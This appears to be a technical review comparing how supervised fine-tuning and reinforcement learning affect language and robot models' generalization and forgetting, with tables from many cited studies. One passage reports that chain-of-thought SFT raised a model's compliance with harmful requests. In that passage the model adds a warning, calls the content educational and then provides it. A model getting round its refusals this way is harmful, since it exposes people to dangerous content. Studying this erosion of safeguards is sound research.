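The comparison with RL is less informative than it looks in the table. Llama's RL run solved only 43 percent of puzzles with the old names, so it had trouble learning even the original task. The Sokoban reward gave 1 point for matching the expert's move and 0.1 for a wrong move in the right format, so it again rewarded agreement with a demonstrator. The chains of thought came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL on the same tasks, and a filter removed those with wrong answers. SFT on them therefore copies a form that RL and the filter had already selected by its result. Lin and colleagues also chose which checkpoints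 to report by their average score on these same tests (leaving out the fake one), which probably inflates the scores in every row.

Another remedy left the prompts alone and penalized changes to the parameters, which kept the SFT model closer to its base model. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 67 percent of puzzles with random symbols, up from zero, but its score with the old names fell from 92 to 77 percent. So the base model already had some of the ability to follow new names, and ordinary SFT had overwritten it. This fits the navigation results, where the starting checkpoint could already switch.

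### Refutation or a wider class

The success of varied prompts refutes a strict version of the SFT half, in which demonstrations can teach only particular strings. The models correctly used "M" to mean right, even though no demonstrator had used it that way.

But a demonstrator who always uses whatever word the prompt assigns also demonstrates the relation between the list and the answer. A new word can fit that relation as a new color can fit the chameleon's matching rule. On this reading, varied prompts widen the demonstrated class without turning it into a class defined by effect.

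The card game partly supports this reading, because the improvement was largely limited to the range covered in training, which used several sets of values for the face cards, none above 10. Llama's success rose from zero to 64 percent when face cards counted as 5 and to 72 percent when they counted as 7. When they counted as 11, 12 and 13, Llama reached only 6 percent and Qwen 7 percent. Chu and colleagues used this last rule change, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments it took chains of thought to reach 86 percent on it. This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported.

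Unfamiliar arithmetic probably explains much of that shortfall. The models trained on varied prompts also solved only 3 or 4 percent of hands that included a plain number from 14 to 19, even though no card's meaning had changed in those hands. They may have interpreted the new rule correctly but been unable to calculate with it.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) formalizes the wider-class reading. In its simplified model, each type of problem has K possible answers, and the test mixes them in different proportions from the training data. SFT generalizes to a new mixture if every answer in it had a training probability of at least 1/log K. RL generalizes to any mixture, because it explores and ends with a balanced distribution over the answers. The card results make the condition for SFT plausible. The claim about RL is harder to apply to real models. In the earlier example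 with responses A and B, RL widened the probability gap in favor of the more common successful response, and the over-trained navigation model never explored the alternative.

None of these tests can fully separate a wide form class from an effect class, because the expert's move remained correct and only its name changed. An experimenter could instead forbid one of the moves in a puzzle that can still be solved without it, but only by a longer route. A model that had learned only to translate the expert's choice into new words should then fail, while one that had learned to get the box onto the target should take the longer route.

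### Robots that must change their movements

For robots, form again means physical movement, as it did for Skinner. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces commands for a robot. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning by training one such model, OpenVLA, to pick up an object with a simulated arm and put it on a yellow plate. Training with both methods used 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varying positions.

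The SFT model trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program. The RL model first trained on 140 demonstrations and then practiced, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate. This reward depends on where the object ends up, not on the arm's path, so it suits the hypothesis better than the rewards in navigation and Sokoban.

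Liu and colleagues then changed the scene's appearance, the objects and instructions, or the physical conditions. The table gives the percentage of successful placements in some of their tests.

| Test | What changed | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Nothing | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| New table surface | Appearance | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong visual noise | Appearance | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| New wording | Instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
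| New objects | Object named in the instruction | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| New starting pose of the arm | Execution | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved midway | Execution | 28.6 | 74.5 |

The RL model already succeeded more often than the SFT model under training conditions, so it helps to compare each model with its own success rate there. Averaged over the tests of appearance, both kept 82 percent of that rate. When the objects, plates or instructions changed, the SFT model kept 69 percent and the RL model 78 percent. When the physical conditions changed, the SFT model kept 51 percent and the RL model 83 percent. RL's advantage was largest where the robot had to move differently to get the same result, as the hypothesis predicts.

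In the hardest test for SFT, the object jumped to a new place at the fifth step. The SFT model often continued despite the error, much like Carr and Watson's rats in the shortened alleys. OpenVLA receives only the current image, so memory of the object's old position can't explain this. The arm's position, partway along a familiar path, may have been enough to trigger the next familiar movement. With an unfamiliar object, the SFT model sometimes kept trying to grasp what it was already holding.

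The RL model recovered, but selection by effect can explain this without present control. During practice, the model had missed objects and tried again, and its arm had passed through a much wider range of positions than the planner's. Reward had strengthened movements toward the object from many of those positions. After the jump, the new image showed the arm some distance from an object, a situation the model had met in practice. No test made the placement unwanted, so these results don't show whether the model would have stopped in that case.

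The planner's demonstrations contained no such recoveries, so SFT may have failed for lack of variety, as in Sokoban. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind stopped helping at about 16,000, though Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000. They didn't test demonstrations in which the arm misses and tries again. They did find that useless steps can do harm. The planner's recordings included moments when the arm barely moved, and a model trained on them often got stuck. Removing these moments, about a third of all actions, largely fixed the problem.

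Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They summarize the original result as an average success rate of about 0.75 for RL and 0.55 for SFT across the changed conditions. In their own runs the gap was smaller, 0.77 to 0.62, because their SFT model did better. That model learned from only 2,000 demonstrations, and its training stopped early. The pattern across kinds of change was similar to the original. RL and SFT scored 0.76 and 0.74 for changes in appearance, 0.75 and 0.60 for language, and 0.82 and 0.46 for action.

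They also ran RL from the finished SFT model. After a million steps, this version scored 0.87 under training conditions but only 0.51 when the action had to change. After the same amount of practice, RL without the full round of SFT scored 0.75 under training conditions and 0.67 on changed actions. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model that has closely fitted the demonstrations is harder for RL to change. The effect is milder than in the over-trained navigation model. However, the experiment used only one or two training runs per condition, and the slower version might have caught up with more practice.

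In another version, RL started from the lightly trained model, and a temporary penalty early in training kept its choices close to the SFT model's. This version reached 0.79 on changed actions after a million steps, close to what ordinary RL achieved after two million. Demonstrations can evidently guide RL without tying the model to the demonstrated movements, as long as their influence fades.

In some other robot models, RL's gains are less specific to changed conditions. *π_RL* (2025) applied the same three kinds of test to a model called π0.5. RL raised success by 126.7 percent under training conditions and by 102.3 percent under changed ones, relative to the level before RL. These gains are similar, so RL may mostly have made the model better at the task in general.

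In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), RL gave π0.5 almost no additional flexibility. The model could find new movements, but the reward was for success on the training instructions and scenes. On every "Swap" and "Task" test, the standard model stayed within 4 points of its score before RL. If a familiar movement succeeds in every training scene, rewarding success does not train the model to check whether the instruction still calls for that movement. Changes to the imitation stage produced gains that mostly remained after the same RL.

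## Experiments that vary the demonstrations and the base model

In Sokoban, varying the prompts removed a failure that had seemed inherent to SFT. Researchers have also varied the solutions a model learns from, how many times it sees them, and which model they train, and any of these changes can determine whether what the model learns from SFT carries over to new tasks. The experiments also complicate the idea of form, because SFT can teach a model a way of working, such as checking an answer before giving it, which the model then uses on quite different problems.

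### From mathematics to other tasks

Training on mathematics can make a model better or worse at other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Those trained with RL usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

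The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. For SFT, they generated solutions with a long chain of thought from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. For RL, they based the reward on the final answer. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
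|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods selected for correct answers, so that alone can't explain the gap. But the filter didn't remove the larger model's way of writing, and SFT trained the smaller model to reproduce all of it. SFT also shifted the model's token probabilities much further from the base model's than RL did.

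The SFT model's HaluEval score of 2.3 percent suggests that some of the damage was to the form of its answers. The test asks for a yes or a no, so guessing should get roughly half the questions right. A score this low probably means that the model seldom gave a yes or no the grader could read, which is different from being unable to spot false information.

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index that divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading when the gain in mathematics is small, so the individual scores are a better guide. For example, a second SFT model, trained on solutions without a long chain of thought, scored 741.5 on the index for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, although the RL model did better on three of the four tests.

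### A fall and a recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the SFT model had not trained for long enough. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one long solution by Qwen3-32B that a program had checked for a correct answer. After one epoch (a single pass through the data), they also found large gains in mathematics and weak or negative transfer elsewhere. With a learning rate one-fifth as large, which makes each update smaller, the model's IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 40.5 percent, close to the 42.3 percent of Huan and colleagues' SFT model.

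They then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs, with scores in percent.

| Point in training | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| A quarter of an epoch | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| One epoch | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
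| Four epochs | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| Eight epochs | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

So an experimenter would have concluded that SFT harms programming and science if they stopped early, but that it helps both if they waited.

Early in training, the model apparently learned to continue solutions like those in the demonstrations before it learned to end them. After a quarter of an epoch, its responses to a set of ordinary mathematics problems averaged 22,700 tokens. No demonstration was longer than 16,384 tokens, so the model was not copying their length. This may help explain what went wrong early on.

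But undertraining explains only part of Huan and colleagues' result. Ren and colleagues didn't repeat the common-sense test, and instruction following didn't recover in every model. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B ended far above its starting point in programming and science, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 42.3 percent. InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score also fell, by about 4 points.

Ren and colleagues also compared repeating a small set of examples with using a larger set once. Both runs had 640 updates of 32 examples each, but one went through about 2,500 examples eight times and the other went through all 20,480 once. The run with repetition scored higher, with 61.7 against 48.0 percent on AIME24 and 59.9 against 46.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Repetition should have transferred worse if it mainly made a model memorize strings.

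The opposite happened in navigation and Sokoban, where longer SFT destroyed the ability to use new action names. The results probably differ because longer training strengthens whatever the demonstrations have in common. In Sokoban this included a fixed set of words that were useless in the test, while a habit of working through a problem in steps remains useful for new problems. Even here, more training eventually did harm. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell on most tests, including those in mathematics.

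### The same problems with other solutions

Ren and colleagues next kept the eight-epoch schedule and changed the demonstrations. One new data set kept the final write-up of each solution but left out the chain of thought. Another paired the same problems with solutions written by people, which were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. The last replaced the problems with Countdown puzzles, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Qwen3-32B again wrote long solutions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B in percent.

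| Demonstrations | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with chain of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final write-up only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with chain of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

(The base model's GPQA-Diamond score is 44.1 percent in this comparison and 41.8 in the earlier one, so a difference of two or three points on that test means little.)

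The most surprising result came from Countdown, which is nearly the same as the card game in which SFT made Chu and colleagues' model worse at handling new card values. Yet when the demonstrations included the trial and error, SFT on Countdown nearly tripled the model's score in competition mathematics and raised its science score by 9 points, although the game contains no science. The model must have carried over a way of working on problems from the game and applied it to mathematics and science it already knew.

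The result for InternLM2.5-20B supports this reading. The model has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but was much weaker at mathematics before training, and training on Countdown raised its AIME24 score only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

The human solutions did harm even though they were for the same problems as the write-ups. Ren and colleagues blame the solutions' quality and point out that Wu and colleagues, who proposed DFT, trained on solutions of this kind, which may help explain why ordinary SFT did so poorly in their experiments. But the human solutions also differ in style from anything Qwen3-14B would write, while the write-ups came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. Zhang and colleagues' work on outlying tokens suggests that unfamiliar style can do damage too. Because the comparison changes both quality and familiarity, we can't tell from it how much each matters.

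### Form at different grains

A demonstration has a form at several levels of detail. At the finest level, a solution is a string of tokens. At a coarser level, it is a series of steps of certain kinds, such as trying an approach, checking the result and going back after a mistake. Two solutions can have the same kinds of steps in the same order without having a line in common. When SFT on Countdown improves a model's mathematics, the model has probably learned a form at this coarser level.

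This makes the SFT half of the hypothesis harder to refute. Whenever demonstrations help with a new task, a defender can say that the model learned a coarser form. For that answer to be testable, it must imply something that would not follow if the model had learned an effect class. A model that has learned a procedure as a form should also carry it out where it is useless, like the children who kept putting the stick into the hole that did nothing.

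After eight epochs of training on the long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-1.7B wrote responses to ordinary mathematics problems that were about ten times as long as before, but its accuracy fell from 58.9 to 56.2 percent. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early on, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it ran out of tokens. On the same problem, Qwen3-14B checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and stopped.

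Ren and colleagues compared how well the larger and small models had learned to predict the words in 11 long demonstrations. The larger model's advantage was greatest for words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a change of direction. They infer that the small model learned the calculations fairly well but not when to reconsider. It could produce words associated with checking without actually checking. The training still raised the small model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from 22.0 to 33.7 percent.

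A procedure can also carry over to situations where developers don't want it. Ren and colleagues gave 300 harmful requests to Qwen3-14B and counted a response as a success if another model judged that it fully met the request. The success rate was 20.0 percent before training, 23.3 percent after SFT on the write-ups, and 53.7 percent after SFT on the same solutions with their chains of thought. The base model often refused briefly, while the model trained on chains of thought tended to begin with a warning, suggest that the information might be for educational purposes, and then provide it.

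Ren and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations taught the model to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that it came to treat refusals as obstacles too. The matched write-ups make this plausible, because they contain the same mathematics and training on them did little harm. The share of responses counted as containing such justifications rose from 6.3 to 67.3 percent, but this is weaker evidence, because a response counted if its thinking contained more than two phrases from a list, and longer thinking is more likely to contain them.

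### Too many alternatives

If SFT teaches procedures, the choice of procedure should matter even when every demonstration reaches the right answer. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* with about 500,000 mathematics problems. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, attempted each problem, and a program removed solutions with wrong answers. The researchers then trained four base models separately on each model's remaining solutions.

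Students trained on the gpt-oss solutions scored higher every time than those trained on the DeepSeek solutions. On average over five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B scored 62.7 percent with the gpt-oss solutions and 57.4 percent with the DeepSeek solutions, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.5 and 29.5 percent. Yet the students reproduced the DeepSeek solutions more closely, with an SFT loss of 0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6 for the gpt-oss solutions. How closely a student matched the demonstrations therefore did not reliably predict how well it would solve new problems.

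Li and colleagues had another model label each step of the solutions. New approaches made up 33.3 percent of the steps in the DeepSeek solutions and 22.5 percent in the gpt-oss solutions. The DeepSeek solutions often proposed one approach after another without any deduction in between, and the students learned the same pattern. Neither training longer nor allowing longer answers closed the gap.

They then retrained Qwen3-8B on half of the DeepSeek solutions. Its average rose from 57.4 to 59.6 percent with the half that had the smallest share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively", and fell to 56.2 with the other half. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions reduced it to 54.5, so the benefit didn't come from removing long solutions. All of these solutions had the same result, and the filter used only their words, so selecting demonstrations by their form made the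 model reach the right answer more often.

The improvement is 2.2 points, less than half of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers, so other differences between them probably matter too. All five tests were in mathematics, so they provide evidence about harder problems of a familiar kind but not about very different tasks.

Trying many approaches is a different procedure from checking one of them, so these results do not necessarily contradict Ren and colleagues' praise of backtracking. Their own counts of backtracking are mixed. After one epoch, the model's wrong answers to science questions contained more than twice as many signs of backtracking per thousand tokens as its correct answers, though harder questions may have led to both more backtracking and more errors. Their evidence supports the value of the whole demonstrated procedure better than that of any one part.

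### Examples the model cannot yet solve

SFT also learns from problems that RL effectively skips. When a model's answers to a prompt are all wrong or all right, they earn equal scores, so RL learns nothing from that prompt. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposed that this implicit selection of prompts explains much of RL's advantage on OOD tests.

Lu and colleagues used the versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. After brief initial training on 400 examples, the model answered every training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each.

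In one task, the model named the object in a photograph, and the OOD tests used artworks and unusually difficult photographs. Training the larger model on hard examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3 to 85.3 percent but lowered its accuracy on artworks from 57.3 to 43.3 percent. Training it on examples of medium difficulty raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by the same amount and slightly improved its accuracy on artworks.

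The next table compares longer runs of the larger model, with scores in percent. The last column averages the two OOD tests of naming objects and two more of locating an object from a description.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Artworks | Difficult photographs | Average of four OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| RL, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
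| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 61.1 |

SFT without the hard examples scored higher than RL on average. The lead is smaller than Lu and colleagues claim, because they report this SFT average as 62.1, but the four scores average 61.1. RL still scored higher on one of the two tests of locating objects, and on both with the smaller model.

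The difference between form and effect can hardly explain RL's original advantage in naming objects. The label was a single word that had to match exactly, so both methods favored the same string, as with the capital of France. A better explanation is that SFT changes the model most when the model assigns the demonstrated answer a very low probability. Lu and colleagues measured larger gradients for hard examples throughout training. These examples made up only 13.5 percent of the data, but adding back even 5 percent reduced accuracy on artworks by 3.7 points.

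Hard examples may also include more mislabeled or ambiguous pictures, in which case removing them would partly clean the data. Either way, the filter selects what the model should copy based on the model's own successes. Much like SFT on filtered successes, this adds information about results to SFT without changing the loss.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The experiments so far filtered complete demonstrations, but others test whether a model can recombine parts of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) includes a task in which the model translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. Training covers every part and every rule for joining parts, but the test contains new combinations, some longer than any in training.

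One study compared SFT with RL that started from an SFT model. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise. On the longer commands, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.9 percent after SFT and 18.5 percent after RL, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.4 and 22.7 percent. In most of the other tests, which included translating questions into database queries, RL scored 1 to 4 points higher.

The errors after SFT support the idea of a form class, at the level of short fragments. Fu and Liu took the wrong answers from two database-query tasks, removed the three-token sequences that also occurred in the correct answer, and measured how common the remaining sequences were in the training data. Those in the SFT models' errors were more common than those in the RL models' errors. So when an SFT model failed on a new combination, it tended to reuse pieces of combinations from its training data.

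RL's advantage nearly disappeared when the models had ten attempts. The SFT version of Llama got at least one of ten answers right on 23.8 percent of the longer commands, as did the version trained with the exact-match reward. The SFT model could already produce the new combinations, so RL mainly made them more likely than the familiar errors and needn't have taught the model a new way of combining parts.

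This reward was also for form, since only one string earned it. Fu and Liu tried another that gave partial credit for the right pattern, even if the actions were wrong. For example, WALK WALK RTURN would get partial credit for matching the pattern of JUMP JUMP LTURN, an action done twice and then a different one. A developer can therefore reward a more general form than an exact string, just as demonstrations can teach one. The pattern reward raised Llama's score on the longer commands to 23.4 percent, but Qwen scored 21.8 percent, slightly less than with the exact-match reward.

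### Unequal comparisons

These experiments weaken the case for blaming imitation itself, but they don't establish that SFT is the better method. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with RL on the same problems for the same number of updates. The RL model scored at most 19.7 percent on AIME24, compared with 66.0 percent for SFT. But Huan and colleagues' RL run reached 55.7 percent from the same base model. The scores of the two RL runs differ by far more than those of RL and SFT in Huan and colleagues' comparison, so the settings of an RL run can matter more than the choice of method. Ren and colleagues caution that they did not match total computation and that RL is sensitive to reward design.

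The methods also differed in the source of their training data. In both studies, SFT used demonstrations from a model more than twice the size of the student, while RL used only the student's own attempts. Lu and colleagues partly checked the effect of this difference in an experiment on mathematics and science problems with images. The larger student averaged 53.9 percent after SFT on a stronger model's solutions, 53.2 after SFT on its own correct solutions and 53.1 after RL. Without the stronger model's solutions, SFT and RL were practically equal, as one would expect from the earlier calculation for SFT on a model's own successes.

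The amount of data usually differs too, because an RL run samples many responses to each problem while an SFT data set often contains only one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that SFT generalized much better when it had as many correct responses as RL, and matched RL when the total number of sampled responses was equal. Carefully mixing solutions from different sources worked better than using a larger model's solutions alone, and SFT overtook RL when it had both the matched amount of data and the mixed solutions. The experiments used only Qwen models, so other model families may behave differently.

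The starting model affects what a comparison measures. Ren and colleagues started with base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so their tests mostly measure what SFT adds. Many other studies start with models that have had this training, so a drop in scores may mean that SFT erased an ability rather than failed to teach one. Fu and Liu ran RL after SFT, so they compared stopping after SFT with continuing with RL.

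The older results may also depend on model size. Many of the failures of SFT were found in models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and in Ren and colleagues' experiments, larger Qwen3 models gained more from the same demonstrations. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, so we don't know how far the trend continues.

Changes that helped SFT often made its data more like the data RL learns from, by including many correct responses to each problem or by using problems that the student can sometimes solve. SFT's success on such data is evidence that its loss can produce flexible behavior, but weaker evidence that demonstrations chosen without regard to their results would do the same.

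## Which of several correct answers a trained model prefers

Training that favors a result does not favor any particular way of reaching it, so the members of an effect class should be interchangeable. Researchers can test this by asking a model questions with several correct answers and checking which answers are still probable after training. RL tends to leave a model closer to its old preferences among correct answers, while SFT replaces them with the demonstrator's. SFT also tends to make a model forget more of its other abilities. Both differences seem to depend mainly on whose answers the model learns from, and SFT does much less damage when the model recently produced the answers itself.

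A trained model needn't give equally good answers equal probability. In the quadratic example, the best policy under a KL penalty kept the base model's 5 to 1 preference between two correct solutions. Rewarding correct answers equally should therefore leave their ratio unchanged, and a correct answer that was rare before training should stay rare relative to the other correct answers.

### Measuring a change of preference

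Researchers often summarize such changes with the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the trained model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = sum over all responses y of π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The logarithm compares the two models' probabilities for one response, and the sum averages this comparison over the base model's responses. The result is zero if the models are identical and large if the trained model has almost stopped giving responses that the base model often gives.

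Suppose the task is to look at a handwritten 4 and name any even digit. The base model is right 80 percent of the time and names each even digit equally often. The table compares it with two trained models, both right 99 percent of the time.

| Model | Probability of "0" | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
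| Trained, no favorite | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Trained, favors "0" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.09 |

The model that favors "0" is no more accurate than the model with no favorite, but it is almost five times as far from the base model. Most of that distance comes from the four correct answers it has nearly stopped giving. Averaging over the trained model's responses instead gives KL(π ‖ π₀), which is 0.18 for the model with no favorite and 1.55 for the model that favors "0".

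### Five correct labels for one digit

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) first trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. They labeled each digit image with a random digit of the same parity, so a 4 might be labeled 0 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothing.

One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded the network for any label of the right parity. The network could reach high accuracy on digits with either method, but its ability to recognize clothing declined more slowly under RL.

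When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted this forgetting against the KL divergence on digits, the runs of both methods fell along one curve. The two SFT labelings did too, although they differed in how much forgetting came with a given accuracy. The curve fit the forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Using KL(π ‖ π₀) instead gave 0.93, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved gave at most 0.58.

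Even a correlation this strong could arise because a third factor, such as longer training, increases both the shift and the forgetting. Two further experiments strengthen the case by changing the labels. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct labeling closest to the base model, which removes the wrong digits and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the right ones. SFT on this labeling caused less forgetting than RL did. In the second, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting.

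SFT on the ideal labeling used the same loss function as ordinary SFT, so the loss function can't be what makes ordinary SFT forget more. The cause must be largely the distribution of answers that the model learns. SFT on the label 0 treats the other four even digits as wrong because the demonstrator never used them, while SFT on the ideal labeling keeps all five. But constructing the ideal labeling requires knowing which answers are correct, so it brings selection by effect into the demonstrations.

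### The same comparison in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They measured forgetting on six general tests. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the SFT solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. RL rewarded success and had no KL penalty.

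RL improved the model on each new task with little loss elsewhere. With SFT, the model reached similar scores only by losing other abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off after SFT on chemistry. The KL divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting, less than in the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

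In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relation. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (an R² of only 0.27 for a linear fit). When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general-knowledge questions, SFT on another model's answers produced a KL divergence of 48.4 and lowered scores on other tasks by 28.9 points. SFT on the model's own answers produced a smaller divergence, 39.3, but a larger drop, 34.6 points.

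But their correlation pools tasks with very different scales. The SFT models had divergences of about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, and at most 62 on the other two tasks. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence of how well KL predicts forgetting within a single task. In all six combinations of model and task, RL had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

KL on the new task is probably a useful indicator of harm to the model's other abilities, but it doesn't fully explain that harm. It measures how much the model's answers have changed, while other abilities should suffer only if they depend on what changed inside the network. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't yet know how the change harms those abilities.

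### Why reward training stays close

Their theoretical argument starts with a filter that keeps only the successful answers sampled from a base model π₀. If the successful answers have a total probability of p under the base model, filtering divides each one's probability by p and sets all others to zero. Of all distributions π that contain only successes, the filtered one has the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). In the digit example, this divergence is −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the filtered distribution and −log 0.16 = 1.83 for always answering "0".

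Policy gradient training with a reward of 1 or 0 can be seen as a repetition of two steps: filter the model's current answers, then fit the model to what remains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the closest always-successful policy that the model can represent. The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible responses, and each is a single choice with a reward of 1 or 0.
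- The policies the model can represent form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient set that neural networks generally do not form.
- That set includes a policy that always succeeds.
- Each fitting step is exact, or its errors add up to a finite total over the whole run.

The last assumption matters for interchangeability. An ordinary policy gradient takes small steps, which fit the filtered answers only slightly better each time. In the three-response example, following these steps until failures fall from 40 to 10 percent widens the lead of the common correct solution over the rare one from 5 to 1 to almost 11 to 1. The procedure in the proof would leave it at 5 to 1. (The errors of the small steps have no finite total here, so the theorem doesn't apply.)

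RL may therefore keep a model closer to its base model than SFT on an arbitrary labeling does, while still narrowing its outputs toward the answer the base model gave most often. If so, the form that survives depends heavily on behavior from before the training, as it did with the cats that rubbed the pole.

Chen and colleagues illustrate another limit with a simulation in which bell curves stand for old and new abilities. When the model had only one curve, which began over the old ability, RL lost 0.70 of the old ability while learning the new one and SFT lost 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model had separate curves for the two abilities, SFT lost 0.12 of the old ability and RL almost nothing, because RL moved only the curve that was closer to the new target. When the researchers moved that target further away, RL began to lose the old ability too. RL's advantage therefore depends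 on the model already having something separate that it can adapt.

### Negative examples or the model's own samples

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and usually lowers the probability of failed ones. Either difference could explain the forgetting, and researchers disagree about which one matters.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images on seven tasks in succession. After the last task, the average score had fallen from its best level by 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO, the common form of RL that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. On science questions, the SFT model fell from 95.2 to 76.1 percent, while the GRPO model fell from 95.6 to 93.0. But RL learned less well than SFT on questions about medical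 images, where GRPO ended at 41.3 percent and SFT at 62.2.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe this group as crediting negative examples, and they tested that idea by separating the two differences. They trained on chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of the answers | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current samples | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| A fixed data set | SFT | SimPO |

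1–0 REINFORCE gives successful answers a weight of 1 and ignores failures. SimPO compares correct answers in a fixed data set with incorrect ones that another model wrote. 1–0 REINFORCE resembled GRPO, and SimPO resembled SFT. If negative examples prevented forgetting, SimPO should have resembled GRPO too. This is good evidence that the model's own samples matter, though it comes from one task and one small model.

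Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with larger models. In their SFT runs, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, and a filter removed the wrong ones. Each cell in the table shows Llama-3.1-8B's gain on the task it was learning, then its average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Task learned | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
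| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
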